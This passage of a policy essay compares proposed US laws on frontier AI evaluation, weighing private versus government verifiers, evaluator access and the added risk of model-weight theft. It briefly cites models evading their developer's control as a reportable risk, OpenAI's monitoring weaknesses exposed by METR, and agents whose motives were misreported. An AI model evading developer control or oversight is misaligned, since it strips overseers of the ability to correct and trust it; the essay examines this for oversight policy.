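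Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July version would have given licensed verifiers access to unredacted material (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This would have removed one of the main limits on METR and Redwood. The verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill. The July text also counts unauthorised access, modification and removal of data as critical safety incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so officials might hear about tampering as well as theft. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could find a serious weakness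 that broke no federal rule.

Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met that threshold. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies the company had advocated since June.

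### Government evaluators or private ones

The Washington Examiner piece argues for private verifiers on the ground that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe. Tests have to be invented, then rebuilt as models improve. The strongest independent work comes from small groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give such groups a legal right to access.

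However, verifiers paid by the companies have a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, payment may not depend on the result, but a company that can choose its evaluator can still hire a more agreeable one the next year. Having the regulator assign evaluators would help.

Government evaluators would not depend on companies for their income, but there is currently little money to pay for them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) raised the question of capacity when reviewing OpenAI's proposals for federal rules. According to Third Way, CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small to assess models systematically. The free credits that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI were worth nearly 3% of that sum and covered six days' work on one incident. A government that wanted evaluators inside every frontier company would need to fund their salaries and either fund their computing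 or make the companies provide it.

### What each added outsider costs

Every evaluator is another person whom a thief could bribe, threaten or impersonate. In the earlier calculation, there was a 9.5% chance each year that at least one of 100 people with access to the weights would be compromised. Adding ten outside evaluators with the same access and the same individual risk of 0.1% would raise that chance to 10.4%. If foreign intelligence services targeted the evaluators and raised each one's risk to 1%, it would be 18%. Government vetting would reduce the danger but not remove it, since Edward Snowden had passed such vetting.

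Most oversight does not require that kind of access, though. Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motives using transcripts, the message board and conversations with staff. The main additional access they needed was the ability to run the prototype, which they could have done through a narrow interface without being able to copy it. Searching the training data would be riskier because it could expose trade secrets or help somebody rebuild the model. An evaluator should rarely need to read the weights directly.

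A transcript of a successful break-in may contain stolen passwords and details of unfixed flaws, so evaluators should read it on the company's machines and not take a copy.

Relying on the companies' own accounts has also let problems go unnoticed. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while preparing material for METR, and METR later exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Outsiders' logins and test environments have caused harm too, but companies can limit access and check connections without turning inspectors away.

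The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators permanently inside companies that are trying to reduce standing access. The two aims are compatible if evaluators stay at the company but get a separate login for each task, which expires when the task ends. If the company alone approved those logins, it could block an awkward inquiry by delaying approval. To prevent this, it could be given a day to grant each request or send the regulator its reasons for refusing, so that the regulator would at least know what it had not been allowed to see.
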